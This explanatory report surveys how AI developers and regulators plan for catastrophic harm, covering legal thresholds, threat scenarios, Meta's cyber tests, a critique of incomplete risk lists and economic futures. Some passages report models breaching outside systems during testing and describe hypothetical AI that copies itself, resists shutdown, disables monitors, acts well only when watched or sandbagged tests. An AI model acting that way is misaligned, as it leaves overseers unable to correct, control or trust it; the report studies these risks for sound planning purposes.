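# How AI Developers Plan for Severe Harm from Their Own Systems

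## Severe harm and the ways of planning for it

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

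These companies plan for severe harm, which means harm on the scale of many deaths, very large economic loss or a lasting loss of human control over AI. Their staff write down how a model could contribute to such an event, test how close current models are to being able to do so, and decide what the company would do. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first such company policies in late 2023. More than a dozen firms had followed by June 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). All six companies named above belonged to the Forum, an industry body, at the time.

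### Why plan for harms that have not happened

Nuclear engineers can estimate risk from the record of past component failures, but AI developers have almost no such record, so they rely on expert opinion and structured guesses about what a future model might make possible. The main reason not to wait for that record, given by the Frontier Model Forum, is that some severe harms could be immediate or irreversible and could arrive with too little warning for a developer to react. Companies also can't easily leave dangerous abilities out of their models, because the same skill in biological research that speeds up the search for drugs could lower the barriers to making a weapon.

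The Forum concedes that planning of this kind can slide into speculation. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, a study of the US government's readiness, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that a threat need only be plausible to deserve a plan, and point out that officials already prepare for terrorism and pandemics without knowing what form they will take or when. This is a reasonable rule for choosing which threats to consider, but it helps much less in deciding how much to spend, because a plausible event can still be very unlikely, and Wasil and colleagues decline to argue for exact likelihoods.

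Governments face a similar problem in deciding when to regulate. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call it an evidence dilemma, because regulating early may entrench bad policy but waiting may leave people exposed. The risks are now hypothetical mainly in their scale. The report notes that some had materialized within a year of the law's passage, when models exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission.

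### The kinds of harm

Developers broadly agree on three areas of concern: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, and AI systems that act on their own in unwanted ways. In the first two, they usually worry about misuse, where a person uses an AI system for a harmful purpose.

**Biology.** Someone with basic laboratory training who keeps failing to produce a known pathogen could use a model to diagnose each failure, in place of the expert they lack. The resulting increase in their chance of causing harm is called uplift. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, sets two levels of concern. The lower level covers models that give novices meaningfully more help towards known biological or chemical threats than the tools of 2021 did. The upper level includes models that help an expert develop a new agent as dangerous as the worst known ones, which OpenAI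 thinks could kill millions. Nuclear weapons get less attention, partly because building one still requires fissile material and specialised equipment that no model can supply.

**Cyberattack.** The Forum's example is an attack that sets off a crash in the financial markets. The ability to carry out such an attack is no longer remote. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model, given the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at "Critical", the higher of its two levels.

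**Loss of control** means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot promptly stop or reverse. The nearest real example came in 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Wasil and colleagues imagine a severe case in which a developer hands much of its research to an AI system, which then becomes able to copy itself, resist shutdown and win over employees.

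**Economic disruption** can be sudden or slow. A cyberattack that freezes trade for a week is sudden, and developers already plan for it as a cyber risk. In a slow disruption, firms in one region might stop hiring bookkeepers and clerks over five years, and wages there would fall. In its public policy agenda of June 2026, OpenAI (2026) lists "workforce and economic transition" under resilience, apart from the safety of frontier models. This suggests that the company sees lost jobs chiefly as a public policy question, outside the work of its safety teams.

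The lists vary even within one company. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It includes harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not track.

### How many deaths, how many dollars

SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will play a material part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property losses. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading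 the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes harm from information that anyone could find elsewhere.

*California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), a survey dated 17 November, still lists SB 53 as California's law on frontier developers' safety policies. New York has adopted the same definition (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*), and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

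OpenAI sets a much higher threshold for severe harm. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, reserves the term for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or that cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but it still judged Astra under the existing one on 1 September.

If "thousands" means at least 2,000, OpenAI's limit for people harmed is about 40 times California's, and its limit for money is at least 200 times California's. The UK's National Risk Register falls in between, classing an event as catastrophic above 1,000 deaths or at tens of billions of pounds of damage. FEMA, the US emergency agency, refers to "extraordinary levels of mass casualties, damage, or disruption" without giving a number.

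No calculation produces the right threshold. The bill's threshold was 100 people when the California State Assembly analysed an earlier draft, and 50 by a later Assembly analysis. OpenAI says it sets a high threshold so that the gravest risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with many smaller harms. For legal purposes it must also use the lower threshold, so its Frontier Governance Framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

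In a hypothetical case, an AI agent running without supervision attacks a hospital network, equipment fails, 60 patients die, and repairs cost $200 million. A foreseeable risk of this event would count as a catastrophic risk under California law, but the event would fall far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold for severe harm.

An event may also exceed OpenAI's limit without qualifying under California's SB 53. Suppose a criminal gang steers a model by hand through every stage of an attack on payment systems, causing $300 billion in lost trade. That loss exceeds OpenAI's limit. SB 53 sets a lower damage threshold but covers only harm that arises in one of three narrow ways. The attack probably does not qualify, because people supervise it throughout and the model never escapes anyone's control. It is also unclear whether lost trade counts as damage to "property".

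Slow harms mostly fall outside both definitions. SB 53 covers only harm from a single incident. OpenAI fully tracks a danger only if, among other tests, the harm would be felt at once or would be impossible to remedy. If bookkeepers lost their jobs over five years, the harm would meet neither requirement, however many of them were affected, as long as governments could still remedy it.

### Six things that are easy to confuse

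People in this field use "scenario", "forecast" and "plan" loosely, and a reader can easily mistake an illustration for a prediction. The table applies six tools to one event, an AI-assisted attack that halts bank payments. All the details and figures are invented.

| Tool | What it is | Applied to the attack on bank payments |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | A prediction about the world, usually with a date and a probability | There is a 30% chance that by the end of 2028 some AI model will be able to break into a large bank's payment system without human help. |
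| Threat scenario | A chain of steps from an actor or a fault, through a model's abilities, to a defined harm | A criminal group uses a model to find an unknown flaw in software that many banks share, enters through a supplier and locks the records, so that no payment clears for four days. |
| Alternative futures | A small set of different, internally consistent pictures of how the world may develop | In one future banks get the strongest models months before criminals do, in another both can download them on the same day, and the defence of the payment system has to work in either. |
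| Risk estimate | A likelihood and a size of harm attached to a threat scenario | In a given year the group has a 1 in 5 chance of getting past the developer's safeguards and then a 1 in 10 chance of halting payments, which makes 1 in 50, with losses of $5 billion to $40 billion. |
| Contingency plan | Instructions for detecting, containing and reporting a harm that prevention failed to stop | If the developer sees its model in such an attack, the duty manager cuts off the accounts within the hour, saves the logs and calls the central bank. |
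| Rehearsal | A practice run in which people make the decisions as an invented crisis unfolds | Managers from the developer, two banks and a regulator hear at 9 a.m. that payments have stopped, and discover by 10 that nobody has authority to switch the model off for paying customers. |

A threat scenario has no probability attached, and it can be useful even if events never follow it. Wasil and colleagues warn that real events will always differ from the scenario. A forecast, by contrast, is worse if it turns out wrong. A risk estimate is most like a forecast because both contain probabilities, but the estimate depends on one particular chain of steps and includes the size of the loss. Alternative futures describe the conditions under which any attack would take place, and they usually include no villain or single disaster.

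In practice, the tools inform one another. The Forum lists forecasting studies and tabletop exercises (discussion-based rehearsals) among the methods researchers use to build threat scenarios. OpenAI reports in its Frontier Governance Framework that it writes risk scenarios, estimates the severity and probability of harm for three of its four kinds of risk, and keeps a separate incident response plan.

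An error in one tool can therefore disable another. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's account in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). This error in prediction left the company without the alarm on which any response depended.

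### Preventing harm, limiting it and protecting the company

Planning to prevent harm covers what a developer does to stop the bank attack from starting, such as training the model to refuse, blocking suspicious users or delaying a release. Planning to limit harm covers what happens once the attack is under way, including how quickly the developer detects the attack and shuts it down, and whom it warns. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, makes the same division, with sandboxes (sealed computing environments) and safeguards in one part and incident response in another. A company also plans for the effects on itself, such as lawsuits, lost customers or a rival pulling ahead.

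The standards that companies borrow from other industries can make it hard to distinguish this last purpose from the other two. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out that ISO 31000, a general international standard, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety standard, defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. For example, a developer that insures itself against claims from the banks reduces its risk under the first definition but leaves the banks' customers as exposed as before. Ziosi and colleagues therefore do not count transferring risk as mitigation.

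Prevention also costs money. Constantin reports that the monitoring OpenAI made compulsory for its most capable training runs in August 2026 adds about 20% to the computing they need. According to Axios, the company also paused training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. So a developer will sometimes accept large expenses and delays for safety, although in this case the breach came first. OpenAI told reporters that the measures were not simply a reaction to it.

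Evidence about motives is harder to interpret. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this, saying the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Because whether the team was disbanded is disputed, the episode cannot show that commercial interests won.

Competition produces a clearer conflict, which appears in OpenAI's written framework. When the company revised the framework in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that it would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. There is a real argument for this, because if criminals can already rent an equally dangerous model elsewhere, holding back a second one protects the banks very little, and the more careful company loses customers. But every developer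 can reason the same way about the one before it. Each release then adds little to the existing danger while the total keeps rising, which the Forum, whose members include OpenAI, calls "risk creep".

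## Threat scenarios and how complete they can be

Threat modelling is the structured work of finding and describing threat scenarios. Much of a developer's other planning depends on it, since staff usually build tests and safeguards against dangers that somebody has already described. They probably won't test for a scenario that nobody has identified.

### From an outcome to a test

Companies organise the work differently, but it generally has five steps. The example is again the attack on bank payments, and its details are still invented.

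1. The team chooses an outcome to prevent. Here, payments stop for four days and losses pass $5 billion.
2. It names who or what could cause the outcome. Here that is a criminal group with ordinary hacking skills and $200,000 to spend. In a loss-of-control scenario it would be a fault in the AI system, such as a tendency to work around restrictions.
3. It lists the steps, which here run from finding a flaw in the banks' shared software, through a supplier's network, to locking the records.
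4. It marks the steps where a model's ability would matter. The group can already buy stolen passwords for the supplier, so a model adds little there. Finding the flaw would take specialists months, and the group has no specialists, so that step is the bottleneck.
5. It designs a test for the bottleneck. Staff give the model a similar program containing a flaw they know about, and record whether the model finds it, whether it can exploit it, and what the attempt costs.

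The fourth step is easy to get wrong. A model can do very well at things criminals already find easy without making the attack more likely. And if the group could buy the flaw from a broker, finding it isn't the bottleneck, and the company has measured the wrong ability.

### Meta's cyberattack scenario

Few companies publish their scenarios. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, compared company policies as they stood in 2025 and found lists of scenarios in Meta's but not in those of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, gives enough detail for a reader to trace one scenario from the feared outcome to a test score.

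Meta begins with outcomes because it expects them to change more slowly than the abilities of any particular model. It holds workshops in which staff and, where relevant, outside specialists look for outcomes and scenarios that are not yet on its list. For some subjects, it has to involve government officials, who have knowledge it lacks. If a workshop identifies a new scenario, staff design an assessment for it. Meta holds these workshops periodically, and also when a model has new abilities or seems likely to contribute to a known scenario.

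An outcome must meet four criteria to enter the framework. It must be plausible, meaning staff can trace a path to it and simulate at least one scenario along the way. It must be catastrophic. It must be "net new", meaning nobody could bring it about today at the same scale or cost without general-purpose AI. Finally, people must feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to remedy it.

One outcome on Meta's list is a cyberattack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, and that AI has made substantially easier or cheaper to carry out. In the matching scenario, an AI system helps attackers break into an organisation whose defences are typical of its kind and either hold it to ransom or steal its most valuable secrets, using much less money or time than they would need without frontier AI. Meta's examples of abilities that would make this possible include running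 an entire intrusion without setting off alarms and mapping a complex network much faster than a professional could.

The tests have two stages. In the first, the model attempts simple "capture the flag" challenges, in which it must exploit a weakness in a single target to find hidden text. Staff give it ten independent attempts at each challenge and work out how likely it is to succeed at least once. If that figure is below 75% in every category of challenge, Meta rates the cyber risk "moderate or lower" and does not run the second stage.

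This cut-off is more cautious than it sounds, because a model that fails most of the time can still trigger the second stage. If every attempt has the same chance of success, *p*, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which reaches 75% when *p* is only about 13%.

A model that reaches 75% in any category gets a provisional rating of "high", and Meta holds back deployment until it has run harder tests. In these tests, the model must break into a simulated corporate network with many machines and standard defences, gain higher privileges, move between machines and reach its objective. The provisional rating would stand if, for example, the model completed one of the most difficult challenges within ten attempts without triggering an alert. To find the upper limit of the danger, staff run these tests before adding safeguards and give the model tools that an attacker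 might use.

It is harder to judge how well a result on the simulated network predicts a real attack. A real company has employees who can be tricked into resetting passwords over the phone, and it may have backups that make a ransom demand pointless. Outsiders can't easily check how closely the tests match the scenario, because Meta withholds the full list of steps while it decides how much it can safely publish.

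The four criteria also exclude some dangers that the company has imagined. If staff can't yet measure a danger rigorously, it goes on a separate list of emerging risks, which the framework describes but does not use to rate models. In April 2026 that list included swarms of drones that attack people, and AI systems that break through the boundaries their developer has set. Meta leaves harms that unfold gradually to other safety processes.

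### The Shanghai scheme and the European Code

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI build each scenario from three parts: the deployment environment (where a model runs and what resources it has there), the threat source (whoever or whatever would cause the harm), and the enabling capability (what the model must be able to do). They use "red lines" for their equivalent of Meta's outcomes and "yellow lines" for the concrete scenarios that could lead to them. The yellow lines act as early warnings.

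Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies the scheme to cyberattacks. Its environments are anonymous criminal servers, a large network of hijacked computers, and a secret state facility with a stock of undisclosed software flaws. The attackers range from people who want to launch many cheap attacks, through highly skilled intruders, to state-backed groups that run long campaigns.

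Crossing three environments with three kinds of attacker gives nine combinations. A team that starts from a familiar crime might never think of some of these, such as a low-budget mass attacker getting hold of a state's private stock of security flaws. A grid forces people to consider such pairings, though it can't add an environment or an attacker that nobody has thought of.

Laboratory tests are also narrower than the scenarios. For its capture-the-flag test, Shanghai AI Lab replaced the criminal servers and state facilities with an isolated environment with standard hacking tools and open internet access. It assumed a moderately knowledgeable attacker who uses the model against known weaknesses. The result therefore covers only a small part of the grid.

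In July 2025 the Lab reported that none of the 18 models it tested had crossed the yellow line for cyberattack. About 13 months later OpenAI placed its Astra model at its own highest level for cyber risk. The two organisations use different scales, but the contrast supports Meta's decision to start from outcomes, because the feared attack hardly changed in that time while models became much more able to carry it out.

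The Shanghai scheme covers more kinds of danger than Meta's framework. AI45Lab's project page, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, lists four domains of risk, each with a different source. Misuse comes from malicious outsiders, and loss of control comes from a model's tendency to undermine control. Accidents come from an operator's error or a model's misjudgment, such as in a power grid where one failure sets off others. Systemic risks come from a poor fit between AI and existing institutions. Although the framework lists accidents, they were not among the seven areas the Lab tested in 2025.

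The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes scenarios. The Code is voluntary, and developers may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The underlying rules took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission due to start a year later.

The Future of Life Institute summarises the three measures in the Code that govern scenarios. Under Measure 2.1, a developer follows a structured process to list systemic risks, taking into account the model's capabilities, tendencies, tools and access. The list always includes four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. Measure 2.2 requires scenarios for every risk on the list. Measure 3.3 requires the developer to use those scenarios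 to model the risks, with methods that are at least state of the art.

Making four risks compulsory makes it harder for a company to leave out an awkward one. A developer that wrote scenarios only for the three areas in Meta's framework would still have to write one for harmful manipulation. The Code is less specific about method. Its chapter on the most advanced models, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lets a signatory use a method below the state of the art if that method is enough to rule out systemic risk conclusively. This condition is hard to meet because a developer cannot conclusively rule out a risk it has not thought of.

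### Why a list may never be enough

In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned of extinction from AI, published an essay on this problem as the work of its named authors. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, reviewed the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All five companies have revised their policies since, but the argument does not depend on the details of any one version. It runs roughly as follows:

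1. A new AI system can cause harm in a way that nobody has imagined.
2. A list of threat scenarios contains only harms that somebody has imagined.
3. The danger from the listed scenarios may therefore be smaller than the total danger, by an unknown amount.
4. A company that goes ahead because it has dealt with its list is treating that unknown amount as small enough to ignore.
5. Unless the company can defend that assumption, it has more confidence than its evidence justifies.

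Few people in the field would dispute that AI systems can surprise their makers. Collman and colleagues give the example of chain-of-thought prompting, where getting existing models to reason step by step brought out abilities that researchers thought the models lacked. They also expect some outcomes to be "unexpectable", because a system that surpasses people in unprecedented ways may do things that no one at a workshop could have thought of. Meta accepts a milder version of the point, acknowledging in a footnote that it cannot claim to have anticipated every scenario.

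A list can also include a familiar harm but miss some of the abilities that would let a model cause it. Google DeepMind's policy was to identify the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause a given harm. Collman and colleagues reply that there may be no such minimum, because several different abilities might each be enough. A model might be able to help someone engineer a pathogen because it has practical knowledge of biology, is very good at learning new skills, or can plan a long project and delegate the parts. A biology test would detect only the first of these abilities.

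Developers can most easily dispute the fourth step. Meta claims only that a model which passes its tests is safe for broad release without special safeguards against the listed scenarios, and it adds that final decisions may take other factors into account. Its framework also allows the highest risk rating for a model that creates a new catastrophic risk the company can neither limit nor measure. But that rule can help only after somebody notices the new risk. Until then, the risk does not affect the decision, which is close to what Collman and colleagues allege.

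Collman and colleagues' best example is Anthropic's policy of March 2025, which called for a compelling case that no threat the company had left unevaluated posed a substantial risk. Yet the policy left out highly persuasive AI on the grounds that Anthropic did not yet understand the ability well enough. They reasonably object that not understanding a danger well is no evidence that it is small.

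Anthropic had clearly imagined persuasive AI, though, so this was a known danger left without a test. The Hugging Face breach looks similar. People had been writing for years about AI systems that get past their developers' controls, but OpenAI underestimated its model. These cases suggest that companies could close some of the gaps in their current plans with better measurement, but we can't infer from them how many dangers remain that nobody has thought of.

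A danger missing from a plan matters more if something is searching for it. If failures happened at random, a plan that covered 99% of the danger would leave 1%. Collman and colleagues borrow a different rule from computer security, where covering 99% of the possible openings may stop only 1% of attacks, because attackers search for the opening that remains. Criminals certainly do this. It is less settled whether AI systems will, but a capable model that keeps trying different routes to a goal could find a gap without intending harm.

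The argument applies to every new technology and doesn't show how much is missing, so it isn't enough by itself to justify telling a company to stop. Collman and colleagues believe that extinction-level disasters are very likely, but they say readers can see the weaknesses in the policies without agreeing. They ask companies to publish an estimate of the total risk, including unknown dangers, even if the number is a guess. A later section on probabilities discusses whether such a number would mean much.

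### Testing without a list

One way to look for threats that scenarios miss is open-ended red-teaming, in which testers with no scenario in mind try to make a model do something harmful or surprising and follow up whatever they find. A tester checking a model's chemistry might notice that it has begun to hide its mistakes, and investigate that instead. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), a proposal to bring methods from other high-risk industries into AI, lists open-ended red-teaming as one of three ways to identify risks, alongside literature reviews and risk modelling. Measure 3.2 of the European Code, as summarised by the Future of Life Institute, requires similar open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour and emergent properties.

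This answers part of the argument, because a tester can come across a danger that was on no list. But testers still choose what to type and what counts as worrying. They may also miss an ability that a model hides, and Collman and colleagues expect highly capable models to be able to underperform on purpose.

Companies can also keep adding to the list. Meta reviews its framework at least once a year, drawing on user feedback, serious incidents and near misses as well as its workshops. Accident investigators in the oil industry do something similar. According to Collman and colleagues, they deliberately document risks that an organisation had not recognised, each with a plan or a manager's signature. Learning from accidents works well when the first one is survivable, but the lesson may come too late if the first one is a catastrophe.

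Repeated workshops could also give a rough idea of how many scenarios are missing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose two teams work separately, one writing 40 scenarios and the other 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The same arithmetic gives an estimated total of 40 × 30 ÷ 20, or 60. The teams have found 50 between them, so about ten are missing. The true number is probably higher, because people with similar training tend to think of the same things and miss the same things. Still, if two teams' lists barely overlap, neither is close to complete.

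A more promising reply is to rely on safeguards that work whatever the cause. For example, a developer could automatically disconnect any test in which a model contacts an unapproved outside computer. The rule works the same way whether the model is trying to copy itself, is looking for an answer to a test question, or has misread an instruction, so nobody has to predict the reason. Collman and colleagues cite nuclear plants as a precedent, because their overlapping safety systems often allow operators to recover even from several unprecedented failures.

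Meta takes a similar approach to loss of control. The company thinks many of the possible harms are impossible to foresee, so instead of trying to list them, it asks what would have to fail first. It currently concentrates on its ability to understand a system before deployment and to monitor it in operation. The scenarios describe ways of losing either ability. In one, AI development moves faster than the company can evaluate new models. In another, a system disables its monitors or learns to behave well only when monitored. Meta assumes that loss of control will eventually lead to catastrophe, so it does not need to know what form the catastrophe would take.

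This shortens the list considerably, because many different disasters would require the same few failures, but a list is still needed. Meta names two further ways to lose control that it can't yet assess rigorously. People might come to depend on AI so heavily that they can no longer oversee it, or a system might escape containment, for instance by copying itself elsewhere. A safeguard also covers only what passes through it, so the rule about outside computers wouldn't stop a model from talking an employee into a terrible decision during an ordinary conversation.

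### Writing catastrophes and pricing them

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), by a group at Harvard, proposes a more systematic way to search for scenarios. It starts from an exercise that the US government already runs for terrorism insurance. The government sends insurers a precise account of a fictional attack, and they have to estimate what they would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. In one account, a car bomb explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday and spreads radioactive caesium about 10 kilometres downwind.

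Carpenter and colleagues want to do the same for AI repeatedly, with the work split between two groups. An agency, which could be a public body, a nonprofit or an insurer, writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. A separate community of underwriters, people with experience in pricing risks, estimates how likely the event is and how much it would cost. The underwriters also update their estimates as real events occur. The agency combines these estimates into a new estimate of the overall risk, publishes it with the story, and writes the next story.

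The stories need more detail than a typical company scenario, and ideally they include a point where a different action would have prevented the disaster. In one example, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and spreads it on the New York subway, where 5,000 people ride in the contaminated cars. The terrorist's request to the AI system is a chance to intervene, because a developer that monitors for such requests can alert the security services, who can then watch the laboratories where someone might make the agent.

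Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those that people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those that God alone knows. Each new story moves an event from the last group into the imagined one. Their mathematical model asks how far wrong an analyst would go by skipping this work and relying mainly on history. For a single imagined risk, the error in expected yearly losses is

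(π − 1) × λ × ξ

Here λ is how often the event happens per year, ξ is its average cost, and π is the chance that the analyst considers the risk. Suppose an event would happen once in 50 years on average (λ = 0.02) and cost $20 billion. If the analyst has a one in four chance of considering it, the error is −0.75 × 0.02 × $20 billion, an underestimate of $300 million a year. With several risks, the errors add up. The analyst also underestimates how widely losses could vary.

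The direction of this result follows largely from the model's assumptions that an analyst who doesn't speculate can't estimate imagined risks better than one who does, and that the underwriters' mistakes about costs average out to zero. If so, leaving out a possible loss can only make the total too low. The more informative results concern when speculation helps and how to organise it. Speculation probably helps most in the early rounds, before other analysts notice the same dangers on their own.

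The model also supports keeping the writers and the underwriters apart. A vivid story can make a remote event feel likely, and a regulator who takes the story at face value might needlessly delay a useful technology. Underwriters who didn't help write the story can say that the event is horrifying but almost certainly won't happen. This works only if they stay calm. Carpenter and colleagues show that when the underwriters are as frightened as the writers, the process can do worse than an analyst who never heard the story.

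This is still a proposal, and Carpenter and colleagues say the best way to find out whether it is useful is to try it. Underwriters who price an imaginary catastrophe never learn what it would have cost, so practice may not improve their estimates quickly. The model also leaves out harms that build up slowly, and it treats disasters as independent, although a power grid failure could cause banks to fail too.

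The combined estimate also excludes events that nobody has imagined, so it can't supply the total risk figure called for in the MIRI essay. Carpenter and colleagues warn that the process might even make matters worse if people who have worked through a hundred disasters start to believe that few remain. A misaligned AI system could also study the published scenarios and choose a course of action that appears in none of them. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios private, though other developers couldn't then learn from them.

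## Alternative futures as a planning tool

A threat scenario describes one route to one disaster. In scenario planning, an older practice, planners describe several contrasting futures, some of which may include no disaster, and look for plans that would work in all of them.

Herman Kahn began writing scenarios in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that worked for the air force. He described step by step how a nuclear war might begin and what might follow, since there was no past war between nuclear powers to learn from. Pierre Wack later developed the method at the oil company Shell. In the early 1970s, when the industry was planning for steady growth, his team gave Shell's managers scenarios in which the price of oil suddenly jumped. When the price roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, the managers had already thought about such a jump.

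Wack separated what was already settled from what was still open. For a planner today, the number of Americans who will turn 65 in 2030 is nearly settled, but whether firms will replace those who retire with people or AI is still open. The scenarios include only the open questions that would change the planner's decision. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK Government Office for Science, combines six of these "critical uncertainties" into five futures. The futures contain no policy intervention, so officials can add a policy and think through what it would change.

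Comparing alternative futures suits harms that build up slowly, such as mass job loss. The jobs disappear as thousands of firms each decide, for sensible reasons, not to replace a clerk who retires, so there is no attacker to stop and no bottleneck for a developer to test. The right government response depends on how many jobs are lost and whether the losses last, so comparing a few possible outcomes is more useful than tracing one path in detail.

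### Three versions of 2030

In September 2026 the Anthropic Institute, a research group within Anthropic, published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. In it, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) describe three futures for the American economy, which they call modest, substantial and extreme change. They assign no probabilities to the futures and say that none is a prediction.

The model treats the economy as a collection of tasks. The share of tasks done with AI is the share AI could affect multiplied by the fraction of those for which people use it. In the modest future both figures are 20%, so people use AI for 4% of all tasks. In the extreme future they are 50% and 60%, so people use it for 30%. "Cognitive" workers are managers, professionals, and sales and office staff, who make up about 62% of employment.

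| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | about 120% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker's effort | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results in 2030** | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
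| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Workers' share of national income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the extreme future, the economy is about a third larger than it would have been without AI, but workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned anyway. Owners of capital receive the whole gain. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would keep cognitive workers' income where it would have been without AI.

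These wage figures depend heavily on how easily the economy can add capital such as data centres. Korinek and colleagues assume the same ease in all three futures, and they acknowledge that the value they use was not measured. When they vary it in the extreme future, the average wage ranges from 9% below its no-AI path to 30% above it. By Wack's standard, the futures should differ in this assumption, because it determines whether the average worker gains or loses.

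### From futures to policies

One reason to model several futures is to be able to plan for them, the Anthropic economist Peter McCrory says in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). The company's main policy proposals are slightly older than the model. In its Economic Policy Framework of June, Anthropic (2026) sorts responses into three tiers by the unemployment rate:

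- At about 5%, it proposes measures that make sense in almost any future. The main one is an investment account for every American, which could hold shares in AI companies. Others include wage insurance and tax credits for firms that retrain and keep their staff.
- At about 10%, it would extend unemployment benefits automatically and help people whose benefits have run out. It would also support rules that slow the pace at which firms replace workers.
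- Above historical peaks, it is not yet ready to advocate specific policies. Its candidates include a basic income, a public fund that invests in AI, and taxes on AI use.

The September futures fit these tiers poorly. In the substantial future, overall unemployment is 4.6%, below the first tier's figure. Yet unemployment among cognitive workers has risen by more than half, and workers' share of income has fallen almost as far in four years as it did in the four decades after 1980. A government that watched only the headline rate would miss both changes. Anthropic advises governments to watch wages and the labour share too, but its tiers include figures only for unemployment.

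Most of the decisions in the framework also belong to governments. Anthropic lists steps firms can take, such as retraining staff, but argues that a company that slows down alone loses the market to competitors that don't.

### Three policies, three futures

According to the framework, some measures that help in a temporary shock could do harm if demand for human work falls permanently, because they tie people's income more closely to having a job. The invented example below shows how a planner might deal with this. The scores measure the benefit to households, where doing nothing scores zero, and the percentages are the planner's guesses at how likely each future is.

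| Policy | Mild change (60%) | Temporary shock (25%) | Lasting fall in demand for workers (15%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax credits for firms that keep their staff | 50 | 30 | −60 | 28.5 |
| Unemployment benefits that lengthen automatically | 20 | 40 | 10 | 23.5 |
| Basic income for every adult | −40 | 10 | 80 | −9.5 |

The tax credits work best in the most likely future because they support firms while staff learn new work. They also have the best weighted average. But if demand for workers falls permanently, the government spends years paying for jobs that produce very little.

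If the planner moves five percentage points from mild change to the lasting fall, the odds become 55%, 25% and 20%, and the credits and the benefits tie at 23. Any further shift in that direction puts the benefits ahead. Hardly anyone could defend 15% over 20% for an event like this, so the case for the credits depends on a distinction that nobody can reliably make. The benefits are the most robust of the three options because they are at least as good as doing nothing in every future.

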